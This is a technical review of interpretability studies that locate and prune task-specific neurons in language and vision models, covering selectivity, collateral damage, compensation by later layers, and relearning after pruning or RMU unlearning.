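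The researchers' example is consistent with this reading. They set the top 5% of language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to zero and asked the model how heat affects a rubber band. The answer contained grammatical mistakes, but the physics was right. When they set the physical-reasoning neurons to zero instead, the answer was grammatical but the physics was wrong. The model evidently still interpreted the question correctly without those language neurons, although this is only one question.

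### Vocabulary and format

Tasks in the same domain also tend to share vocabulary. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings, so shared neurons could reflect the topic more than the reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity, which they measured in four ways. These groupings all matched the domains less well than the grouping based on neurons. The best of them used sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning) and had an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neurons.

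They also used regression to test whether belonging to the same domain predicted overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with all four measures of similarity, but the coefficient for domain was only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, which best capture meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three.

Even a perfect measure of meaning wouldn't account for the format of the question or the answer. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. Many arithmetic tasks have numerical answers, and the researchers scored neurons at the last token before the answer. Neurons that help the model output any number could therefore look like arithmetic neurons. Zhou and colleagues found that in mixture-of-experts models, changing the format can change which neurons matter even when the content is similar.

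But format can't explain everything, since Han and colleagues report that arithmetic problems involve the same neurons whether they are written in digits or in words. Three social tasks also use two worked examples, which may have made social and physical reasoning look less separate than they are.

### The comparison with GPT-2

If the four groups came from vocabulary or format, they should also appear in a model that can't solve the problems. So Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small. They counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% on language, but 9% on social reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 3% on formal reasoning. Its reasoning scores were below chance because it tended to pick the same answer for both versions.

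Overlap in GPT-2 was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them. Without the language tasks, it was only 1.6 times as high, a barely significant difference. This fits the idea that separate neurons for reasoning appear only in models that can reason.

However, GPT-2 differs from the six larger models in many other ways. Each larger model has at least 190 times as many parameters, came out years later, and received instruction tuning. GPT-2 also has so few neurons that the top 0.1% contains only about 37. Two tasks that share a single neuron therefore have a Jaccard index of 1.4%, so the estimates are much noisier than those for sets of 1,300 or more neurons.

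The contrast is also smaller than the paper suggests. Han and colleagues describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model. They measure it with Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the typical spread. The effect was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models, so GPT-2's was more than half as large as the lowest of theirs. Comparing checkpoints of one model from before and after it learned to solve the problems would better test whether ability matters.

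### Misleading values and missing information

The losses in the main experiment are also larger than those from only removing information. When a model is adding 86 and 15, a value taken from 86 + 16 is evidence for the wrong answer, whereas an average doesn't favor any answer. Han and colleagues compared the methods in Qwen2.5-32B. The figures are losses in percentage points, with the average loss in other domains in brackets.

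| Domain | Value from the alternative problem | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

Every method reduced performance more within the domain than outside it, so the relative specialization doesn't depend on misleading values. But the evidence that the model needs these neurons is much weaker than a loss of 32.9 points suggests. Setting the neurons to average values lowered formal reasoning by 8.0 points, and physical and social reasoning by less than two. The model kept most of its ability to solve these problems without the information in the selected neurons. Other neurons may carry the same information, or much of the computation may take place in neurons outside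 the top 0.1%.

### Selecting more neurons

Han and colleagues also varied the share of neurons they selected. The overlap figures in the table are averages over the six models. The losses come from Qwen2.5-32B, with the original kind of ablation and each domain weighted equally.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Overlap expected by chance (%) | Loss within domains | Loss across domains | Ratio of losses |
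|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The difference between domains remained significant, but it was greatest among the highest-scoring neurons. The overlap ratio falls partly because larger sets share more neurons by chance, and the ratio of losses may shrink because accuracy within a domain can fall only so far. Neither effect explains the added loss in other domains. Expanding the selection from 1% to 5% of neurons lowered accuracy by another 14.0 points within the domain and 10.4 points elsewhere, so the added neurons were nearly as important to other domains as to the one they were selected for.

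## Pruning a skill's neurons and measuring what else is lost

Removing certain neurons and testing what a model can still do shows whether it needs them for only one skill. Wang and colleagues' pruning experiment on RoBERTa didn't test this, because they kept the skill neurons and removed most of the others. Several later teams removed the skill neurons instead, some to learn how models are organized and others hoping to delete a dangerous skill and leave the rest of the model usable.

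### What makes a removal clean

A removal is clean if the model loses the target skill and little else. Checking this takes three measurements:

- **Target loss:** how much worse the model does on the skill, including rephrased and harder problems.
- **Collateral damage:** how much worse it does on related tasks and on unrelated ones.
- **Random control:** how large both losses are after pruning the same number of random neurons, ideally from the same layers.

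Suppose an engineer uses two-digit sums written in digits to look for a model's addition neurons, then prunes the top 1%. The table gives invented accuracies (%).

| Test | Before pruning | Addition neurons pruned | Random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums in digits | 90 | 20 | 87 |
| The same sums in words | 85 | 62 | 82 |
| Three-digit sums in digits | 70 | 9 | 66 |
| Subtraction | 80 | 24 | 77 |
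| Reading comprehension | 75 | 47 | 73 |

Pruning these neurons mainly removes the model's ability to handle digits, not its ability to add. Accuracy on sums written in digits falls from 90% to 20%, but the model still solves most of them when they are written in words. Pruning also harms reading comprehension more than addition in words. Compared with random pruning, reading comprehension falls by an extra 26 points and worded sums by an extra 20.

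Most of the studies below report relative losses, which can understate how much ability a model has lost. A fall in accuracy from 50% to 25% is a relative loss of 50%, but on a four-option test it leaves the model no better than guessing.

### Selective pruning of coding ability

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove coding ability from OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa. They used code from GitHub as the text to forget and the Pile, a large mixed collection from which they had filtered most code, as the text to retain. Their main importance score for a neuron is its average absolute activation on a dataset, and they rank neurons by the ratio

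score = importance on code / (importance on other text + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose neuron G averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text, while neuron H averages 3.0 and 2.5. Ignoring ε, G scores 6 and H scores 1.2. Although H is far more active on code, the method removes G first because H is also active on everything else.

The ratio doesn't account for a neuron's output weights, so a high-scoring neuron may have little effect on the model. Pochinkov and Schoots also tried three other importance scores: how often the activation is above zero, its root mean square, and its standard deviation. The choice of score made little difference for feed-forward neurons in OPT but a substantial difference for those in Galactica.

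The method deletes the top 2% of feed-forward neurons, recalculates the scores by running the pruned model on both datasets again, and repeats until no neurons are left after 50 steps. Recalculating matters because other neurons may take over a function when the original ones are deleted. In a test on OPT-1.3B, a single cut worked about as well at first, but with larger cuts, accuracy on code sometimes rose again.

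The researchers measured how often the model's most likely next token was correct. In OPT-6.7B, lowering accuracy on code by about 35% also lowered accuracy on other text by 5%, and lowering it by 80% lowered accuracy on other text by about 20%. The ratio of the loss on code to the loss on other text thus fell from roughly 7 to 4. Han and colleagues' domain ablations similarly became less selective when they included more neurons.

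The next table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop in accuracy on other text during the 50 steps. The attention neurons are units inside attention heads.

| Model | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

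Feed-forward neurons were the better target in every model except Pythia. Pythia's developers trained it without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialized, though they had expected the opposite because dropout should encourage redundancy. The models also differ in training data and other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

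These gaps somewhat overstate how well the method works, because each is the best of 50 steps. Random pruning can also produce a gap if accuracy drops more easily on one kind of text than on the other. When the researchers reversed the task and tried to remove the model's ability on general text while keeping its ability on code, some of their attention-based rankings did worse than random selection.

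It is also unclear what the models lost. Many of the tokens in a program are brackets and indentation, and a model could get worse at predicting these without forgetting how to program. The separation between code and general text was slightly clearer when the researchers ignored the 50 most common tokens and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten, so punctuation probably doesn't explain all of the separation. But they say they don't know whether pruning removed knowledge of coding or the ability to handle text formatted like code. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

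### Subjects and genres in Mistral 7B

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, used a similar method to compare 19 kinds of text in Mistral 7B. For each kind, they pruned neurons until next-token accuracy on it fell to about 80% of its original value, which took 3.4% of the neurons on average. They then tested each pruned model on the other kinds of text and on MMLU's exam questions. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained for five of the 19 kinds.

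| Text pruned | Same text | Other texts | Related exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 79 | 98–101 | College chemistry 80, high-school chemistry 86 |
| Biology | 78 | 96–100 | College biology 75, high-school biology 85 |
| Code | 78 | GitHub 80, Stack Exchange 86, others 93–99 | High-school computer science 92 |
| Court opinions | 78 | 93–100 | Professional law 100 |
| Philosophy papers | 78 | European Parliament 44, others 88–98 | Philosophy 77 |

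The results were clearest for chemistry and biology. The exam results are especially useful because the researchers chose the neurons by their activity on subject texts, and the exam questions were in a different format. Pruning the chemistry neurons lowered accuracy on chemistry questions about as much as on chemistry text. Pruning the law neurons lowered accuracy on court opinions by 22% but didn't change accuracy on law questions, so those neurons may have been used more for the style of the opinions than for knowledge of the law.

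Pruning failed to target philosophy selectively. Removing the philosophy neurons hurt performance on European Parliament proceedings far more than on philosophy papers, and far more than removing the Parliament neurons did. The damage between two domains could also be unequal. Removing the code neurons left the model with 86% of its accuracy on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, but removing the Stack Exchange neurons left it with only 76% of its accuracy on code.

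Small differences in exam accuracy mean little. After the code neurons were pruned, accuracy on abstract algebra rose to 118% of its original value, which on a 100-question test could be a change from 28 correct answers to 33. Pruning biology neurons also lowered accuracy on econometrics to 84% of its original value, about the same as on high-school biology. Pochinkov and colleagues report no comparison with random pruning, so it is hard to say how much of this damage would come from removing any neurons.

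They also selected neurons in a Mistral model with random weights. Some of the same pairs of texts shared many neurons in that model too, so part of the overlap comes from similarity between the inputs, not from anything the model learned. With training, overlaps between dissimilar texts mostly shrank, while those between similar texts, such as two collections of medical papers, persisted or grew.

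In a vision transformer, the researchers pruned neurons for groups of image classes, such as insects. Removing one group often harmed similar ones, and selectivity fell considerably when they aimed for a loss of 80% instead of 50%. These cuts were larger, averaging 12.5% of the neurons. The researchers suspect that the attention layers, which they left intact, still carried enough information to recognize the images.

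### Subtracting what other tasks need

Mathematics is a harder target than chemistry text, because word problems also require reading. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, addressed this by excluding anything that seemed important for another task. They pruned individual weights instead of whole neurons, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For a weight w that multiplies an input feature, the importance on one example is

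importance = |w| · ‖x‖

where x lists the feature's values over the example's tokens and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The researchers add up these scores over 500 mathematics problems, and separately over 500 examples of reading comprehension or general knowledge. They take the top K% of weights in each layer for each task, then prune those on the mathematics list that are not on the other list.

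Pruning every weight on the mathematics list destroyed the models' ability to solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but also ruined their reading comprehension and general knowledge. Pruning only the weights left after the subtraction still eliminated mathematical performance, but lowered scores on the other two tests about as much as pruning an equal number of random weights. The method still worked with one example of each task instead of 500, but it did more damage to other abilities.

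This is among the strongest evidence for a clean removal, since the target skill was nearly completely lost and the experiment included a random control. The subtraction makes the result somewhat less surprising because it protects weights that matter for the tests of collateral damage. But the researchers used either reading or general knowledge for the subtraction and tested both, so one of the two tests always covered an ability that the subtraction hadn't used.

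The difference in format is a more serious concern, because GSM8K requires the model to write out several steps of reasoning, whereas the other two tests are multiple choice. A model that could no longer write a coherent explanation would fail GSM8K but might still pass the others. A better control would be a task that requires equally long answers but no mathematics.

Christ and colleagues also tried eight values of K, from 0.01% to 15%, and reported the one that worked best. The best value for Llama 3.2 1B was 15%, so the method starts with a large share of the weights before the subtraction reduces it. The surviving weights were spread fairly evenly through the layers. Multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised GSM8K performance by 4% to 17%, which suggests that they help with mathematics and are not just fragile. Scaling random weights also helped in some models,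 but less consistently.

### Removing one human language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that are active mainly in one or two of seven languages. They measured how often each neuron's gate value was above zero in each language, then divided these frequencies by their sum to get shares q₁ to q₇. The neuron's score is the entropy of the shares:

entropy = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ

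A neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in all seven languages has the maximum entropy, log 7, which is about 1.95. One that is active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of the tokens in each other language has an entropy of 1.23. Tang and colleagues chose the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that were not often active in any language.

In LLaMA-2 70B, English had only 836 such neurons, while each of the other languages had about 5,000 to 6,200, or 0.2% to 0.3% of the total. Setting one language's neurons to zero raised perplexity mainly in that language, and the researchers describe the effect on the others as negligible.

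Their results on written answers are less clear-cut. GPT-4 rated answers to open-ended questions in six languages on a scale from 1 to 10. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much lower the ratings were after zeroing the selected neurons than after zeroing random ones.

| Neurons set to zero | Loss in that language | Average loss in the other five | Largest loss in another language |
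|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.72 | 0.50 | Indonesian, 0.86 |
| French | 1.72 | 0.63 | Spanish, 1.06 |
| Spanish | 1.34 | 0.84 | French, 1.65 |
| Vietnamese | 0.79 | 0.64 | French, 1.03 |
| Indonesian | 1.58 | 0.56 | French, 1.12 |
| Japanese | 1.15 | 0.57 | Indonesian, 1.05 |

For each of the six languages, removing its neurons lowered its own score more than it lowered the other five on average. But removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score more than the Spanish one, and removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered both the French and Spanish scores more than the Vietnamese one. The ratings are noisy, since zeroing random neurons raised the Indonesian score by 0.26, but noise of that size can't explain most of the losses in the other languages.

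Some of the damage comes from shared neurons. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of theirs, probably because the languages share characters. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) reports that in Mistral and Vicuna, languages from the same family shared more of their neurons. Language family doesn't explain why removing Vietnamese or Indonesian neurons made performance in French worse, although all three languages use the Latin alphabet.

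Tang and colleagues also give an example in which LLaMA-2 70B, without its Simplified Chinese neurons, answered a question about climbing Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English. The answer was still about reaching the summit, so the model had evidently interpreted the question correctly. At least in this case, the neurons mattered more for writing Simplified Chinese than for reading it.

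The neurons a model needs to write a language don't necessarily help when teaching it to do more in that language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) concludes that these neurons don't help a model apply what it learned in one language to another.

### Task-specific and shared neurons

All of these methods try to avoid neurons that serve several tasks. Two studies from 2026 instead measure how much damage comes from pruning these shared neurons and how much comes from pruning neurons that appear in only one task's set.

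Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, used four multiple-choice tasks: commonsense reasoning, recognizing named entities, identifying types of phrase and judging sentiment. They estimated each neuron's effect on the probability of the right option by adding up gradients as the neuron's activation rose from zero to its usual value. They presented each question with its options in three orders, which reduced the influence of lucky guesses. For each task, they chose 100 neurons that supported the right answer and 100 that worked against it.

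To lower performance, the first experiment set supporting neurons to zero and doubled the activations of opposing ones. It changed 100 neurons in total, only about 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in the 7-billion-parameter models. A second experiment did the same with 100 neurons that belonged to more than one task's set. The table gives the average relative loss of accuracy (%) over the four tasks.

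| Model | 100 neurons chosen for the task | 100 shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 51.4 | 38.5 |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 33.0 | 14.5 |

Changing 100 random neurons had almost no effect. In Baichuan, changing the shared neurons did nearly as much damage as changing those chosen for each task, so most of the original loss there may not be specific to the task. The larger LLaMA model shows the clearest difference, though its losses were also the smallest.

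When Li, Pang and colleagues discarded the neurons shared across tasks, the remaining neurons mainly affected their own tasks. This supports some specialization, but the model answers all four tasks with a letter, so neurons that help it choose a letter would be counted as part of a shared language ability.

The drop in sentiment accuracy also looks odd. LLaMA 2-7B originally scored 56%, so a relative loss of 66.9% leaves about 18.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had added "Not Sure" as a fourth option that was never correct. If the altered model chose it more often, its accuracy would fall even if it could still judge sentiment.

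*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) studied tasks with more varied answers in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models had to answer a question about an image, read text in it, describe it, or decide whether a caption matched it. All four tasks used the same set of images, so differences between images can't explain why the tasks needed different neurons.

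One study selected the top 1% of neurons for each task, ranked by how much each contributed to the right answer along paths from important attention heads. Masking these neurons reduced performance by 5% to 37%, depending on the task and model, compared with at most 3.3% for random neurons. Each task also seemed to depend largely on a few attention heads, since masking more than about 25 to 30 did little further damage.

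They then grouped the selected neurons by the tasks whose sets included them. The next table shows the relative losses (%) for the group found only in the tested task's set and for the most damaging shared group.

| Task | LLaVA: task-specific | LLaVA: shared | Qwen: task-specific | Qwen: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 5.9 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 26.0 |
| Reading text | 6.5 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 12.5 |
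| Captions | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.4 | 16.1 |
| Matching captions | 2.7 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

In all eight cases, pruning one shared group did more damage than pruning the task-specific neurons, while pruning random groups of the same size as the shared group did little. The most damaging group always included neurons for answering questions about images, so these seem to help with the other tasks too. There were fewer shared neurons overall than task-specific ones.

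The table compares the task-specific group only with the shared group that was most damaging to prune, out of seven. In every case, pruning the task-specific neurons did more damage than pruning any of the other six shared groups. The neurons common to all four tasks were never the most damaging group to prune, which is evidence against a general-purpose core that accounts for most of the model's performance.

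Removing task-specific neurons did little harm to the other three tasks, but it also left most of the target skill intact. The effects on the other tasks ranged from a loss of 2.4% to a gain of 3.8%, with a slight improvement on average. Gains could mean that the neurons had been interfering with other tasks, but random masking also produced a small gain on one of them. The largest loss on a target task was 14.8%, less than half of the 36.5% lost when that task's whole set of neurons was removed.

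### How the replacement value changes the loss

In most of these experiments, the researchers set neurons to zero, which may not be the best way to remove only the target skill. Suppose neuron G's activation is never negative and averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text. Setting it to zero removes its response to code but also lowers its average activation on other text by 0.1. Fixing it at 0.1 would still remove most of its response to code but leave its average contribution to other text unchanged.

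Pochinkov and Schoots tried to offset the loss of each pruned neuron by adding its average contribution on the retained text to the layer's bias. This did not work well in early tests on attention neurons. Those tests don't settle whether it would work for feed-forward neurons, whose activations are more often near zero anyway.

Another of their experiments shows how much can depend on a few neurons. They pruned LLaMA 2-7B to make it produce fewer toxic comments. Removing 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons reduced the share of toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero and lowered the MMLU score only from 33.6% to 33.0%. Removing the same amount again reduced the MMLU score to zero and raised perplexity above 100,000.

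The researchers suspect that the second step deleted feed-forward neurons with very large activations. Transformers repeatedly rescale each token's vector to a standard size (layer normalization), so removing one huge value changes the relative size of everything else. If the value was nearly constant, replacing it with its average should have avoided the collapse. Such a collapse would appear as an enormous loss on any skill they tested.

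Li, Pang and colleagues lowered performance without silencing any neurons. Doubling 100 opposing neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 44.6% in LLaMA 2-7B, slightly more than the 42.1% from zeroing 100 supporting ones. In Baichuan, the figures were 28.9% and 46.0%, respectively. A large loss after doubling shows that the neurons can disrupt the task, but it is weak evidence that the model needs them for it.

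Misleading replacement values can also exaggerate how much a model depends on its neurons, as they did in Han and colleagues' domain ablations. Zero or an average is therefore a more relevant replacement when the claim is about removing a skill.

### The cleanest removals

Pochinkov and Schoots achieved the most selective removal, with a single image class. They reduced a vision transformer's accuracy on pictures of rockets from 93.9% to zero, while its accuracy on the other 99 classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. But recognizing rockets is a much narrower ability than programming, and is closer to a stored category than to a skill.

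Among broader targets, the best case for nearly complete removal is mathematics in Christ and colleagues' experiments, which pruned individual weights, starting from as many as 15% of them. The best cases for pruning whole neurons are chemistry and biology in Mistral, but after cuts of a few percent the models still kept almost four-fifths of their accuracy on the target text. Pruning reduced coding ability much further in OPT but clearly harmed performance on other text. Targeting single languages took cuts of well under 1%, which still caused damage elsewhere.

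Tests with rephrased problems are rare. The closest is the test of Mistral on exam questions, which confirmed the loss for chemistry and biology but not for law. Christ and colleagues found that the weights they identified mattered for more than one set of mathematics problems, including the harder competition problems in MATH. Li, Pang and colleagues changed the order of the answer options but not the wording of the questions.

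The main results in all of these studies also describe models immediately after the intervention. Pochinkov and Schoots recommend measuring how much retraining a pruned model needs to regain the skill, but they didn't do so because of the cost. Their figures therefore don't show whether a pruned model has lost its coding ability or could relearn it in a few steps.

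## Why a pruned skill can persist or return

A pruned model can keep a skill because pruning missed some of the neurons involved, or because later layers compensate for the removed neurons. If training continues after pruning, the model can also relearn the skill. Any of these could help explain why models often kept most of a skill after losing the neurons that seemed to matter most for it.

### Phrases that share neurons

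In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest groups of feed-forward neurons that reveal a given property of a text. They trained classifiers, each limited to between 1 and 256 neurons, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included 21 two-word phrases such as "social security", which means something different from its separate words.

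Many single neurons distinguished a phrase almost perfectly from other word pairs that contained one of its words, but on a wider range of text they were also active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, "social security" activated three neurons in one layer, and each could be even more active on something else. Only the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other combinations of tokens. Phrases can share neurons well because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so a neuron never has to represent two phrases at once.

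Suppose that "social security" gives each of the three neurons an activation of 1, while an unrelated phrase gives one of them 2 and the others 0. A later layer can detect "social security" by checking whether the sum is above 2.5. Pruning one neuron lowers that sum to 2, so the phrase is harder to detect, but two-thirds of its signal remains. Removing the whole signal requires pruning all three neurons, which also erases the signal for the unrelated phrase. Removing only the component along (1, 1, 1) would do less harm, because the unrelated phrase's activations would change from (2, 0, 0) to about (1.33, −0.67, −0.67).

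This argument about pruning is an inference from how the neurons respond. It applies best to early layers, since Gurnee and colleagues found middle-layer neurons that seemed dedicated to one context, such as French text or Go code. Setting one French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French by 8% on average and hardly affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, so any single neuron is likely to matter less. Larger models can also divide a broad property among several narrower neurons, and zeroing one of them then has very little effect.

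### Compensation in later layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one layer of a model, later layers changed their output in ways that partly made up for the loss. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways:

- **Direct effect:** how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed.
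- **Total effect:** how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and the later layers can react.

In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. After the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the top answer lowered it less.

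In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer adds 2.0 to the logit, removing it would then lower the logit by only about 0.6. The model's training didn't use dropout, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

These were ablations of whole layers in one model, on one kind of prompt. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families on general text. Later parts of the models still compensated for the loss of many heads, but only partly, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the head's own contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

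Some of the compensation comes from the final layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a helpful head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔD

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the expected 0.5 loss even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough.

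Other compensation comes from neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons often account for much of the compensation on a given token, but which neurons do so varies between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

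Layers also commonly cancel part of each other's output in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Some apparent repair after an ablation may therefore occur because the next layer no longer makes its correction, rather than because the model has a backup copy of the skill.

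### Importance scores from single ablations

Compensation can distort any score that comes from ablating one unit at a time. Suppose neuron P adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, and neuron R adds 0.7 only when P's output is missing. The losses are:

| Neurons ablated | Loss in logit |
|---|---|
| P | 0.3 |
| R | 0 |
| P and R | 1.0 |

Scoring the neurons separately understates P's importance and misses R. Pruning only P therefore leaves most of the skill intact. Recalculating the scores after each cut, as Pochinkov and Schoots did when they removed coding ability, would help because R's score rises to 0.7 once P is gone.

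The example also shows that a model can use a neuron without needing it much. P produces the answer in the intact model, but the model does nearly as well without it. A small loss after ablation is therefore evidence that the model doesn't need a neuron, though the intact model may still use it.

Rushing and Nanda think that compensation rarely hides the most important components, because these matter so much more than the rest that they rank near the top even when their importance is greatly underestimated. Errors are more likely for components near the cutoff. Results also depend on the value used to replace a component's output. Zero-ablating one Pythia-160M head sometimes raised the logit of the right answer even though the head had been supporting it, because zeroing changed the length of the residual stream so much. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling fixed.

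Neither team removed groups of skill neurons, so their percentages can't be applied to the earlier pruning results. Those results would be easier to interpret if researchers also recorded which later neurons changed their contributions after pruning.

### Relearning after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested how easily a pruned model recovers when training continues. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to recognize names of people, places and organizations. They then ranked the models' units by how differently they responded to place names, pruned the top half, and retrained the models on the same task. The table gives F1 scores for recognizing all kinds of names. F1 combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

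| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name units pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name units pruned | DistilGPT2, random units pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Retrained for 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Retrained for 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and regained most of it within two epochs. In DistilGPT2, random pruning did far more damage than pruning the place-name units, so there is little reason to think the selected units were especially important to this model. Its final score was also higher than its original score, which suggests that the first round of fine-tuning stopped too early.

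The response to place names partly moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the most responsive units fell from 22.1% to 9.0%, while layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20.1%, after adjusting for how many units survived in each layer. In GPT-2, the responsive units ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers. Units that took over responding to place names had often responded to something similar before. One DistilBERT unit was originally most active on words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it also responded to "Damascus" and "Palestinian", and after eight, "Bronze" was back among its top five words. Relearning can thus make neurons more polysemantic, which would make a second round of pruning harder to target.

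The experiment shows that the skill is easy to teach again, but not that it survived the pruning. Lo and colleagues retrained the models on labelled examples of the same task, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so recovery in two may not be much faster than learning the task for the first time. They also removed half of all units, much more than most of the pruning studies removed, and these units appear to be coordinates of each layer's output rather than feed-forward neurons.

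A model that never learned the skill would be a better comparison. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for knowledge of biology in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. They measured how many tokens of biology text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model.

| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to recover |
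|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Biology articles left out of training | 85 million |
| Biology and related subjects left out of training | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tunes a trained model to push its internal vectors for the unwanted text towards a random direction. The RMU model recovered about seven times faster than models trained on hardly any biology, so RMU must have left much of the knowledge in place.

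The same weakness appears in a much larger model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, then rose to 78.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. RMU changes weights without deleting neurons, so these results don't measure recovery from pruning, but they show that a low score immediately after an intervention can be a poor measure of what the model has lost.

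### Reserving neurons during training

Developers can reserve some neurons for a capability and train the model to use them, instead of searching a finished model for separate neurons. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) did this by controlling which weights each piece of text can change. The model processes all text as usual, but on text related to the target capability, a mask blocks or weakens the gradients for the ordinary neurons in selected layers, so learning takes place mainly in the reserved ones. Deleting the reserved neurons after training should remove the capability.

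The method can work even when many relevant texts are unlabelled. In one experiment, routing only the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream also made that coordinate associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This effect is called absorption. Once the reserved part of the model contains useful features, it reduces the model's errors on related text, so training puts less pressure on other neurons to learn the same features.

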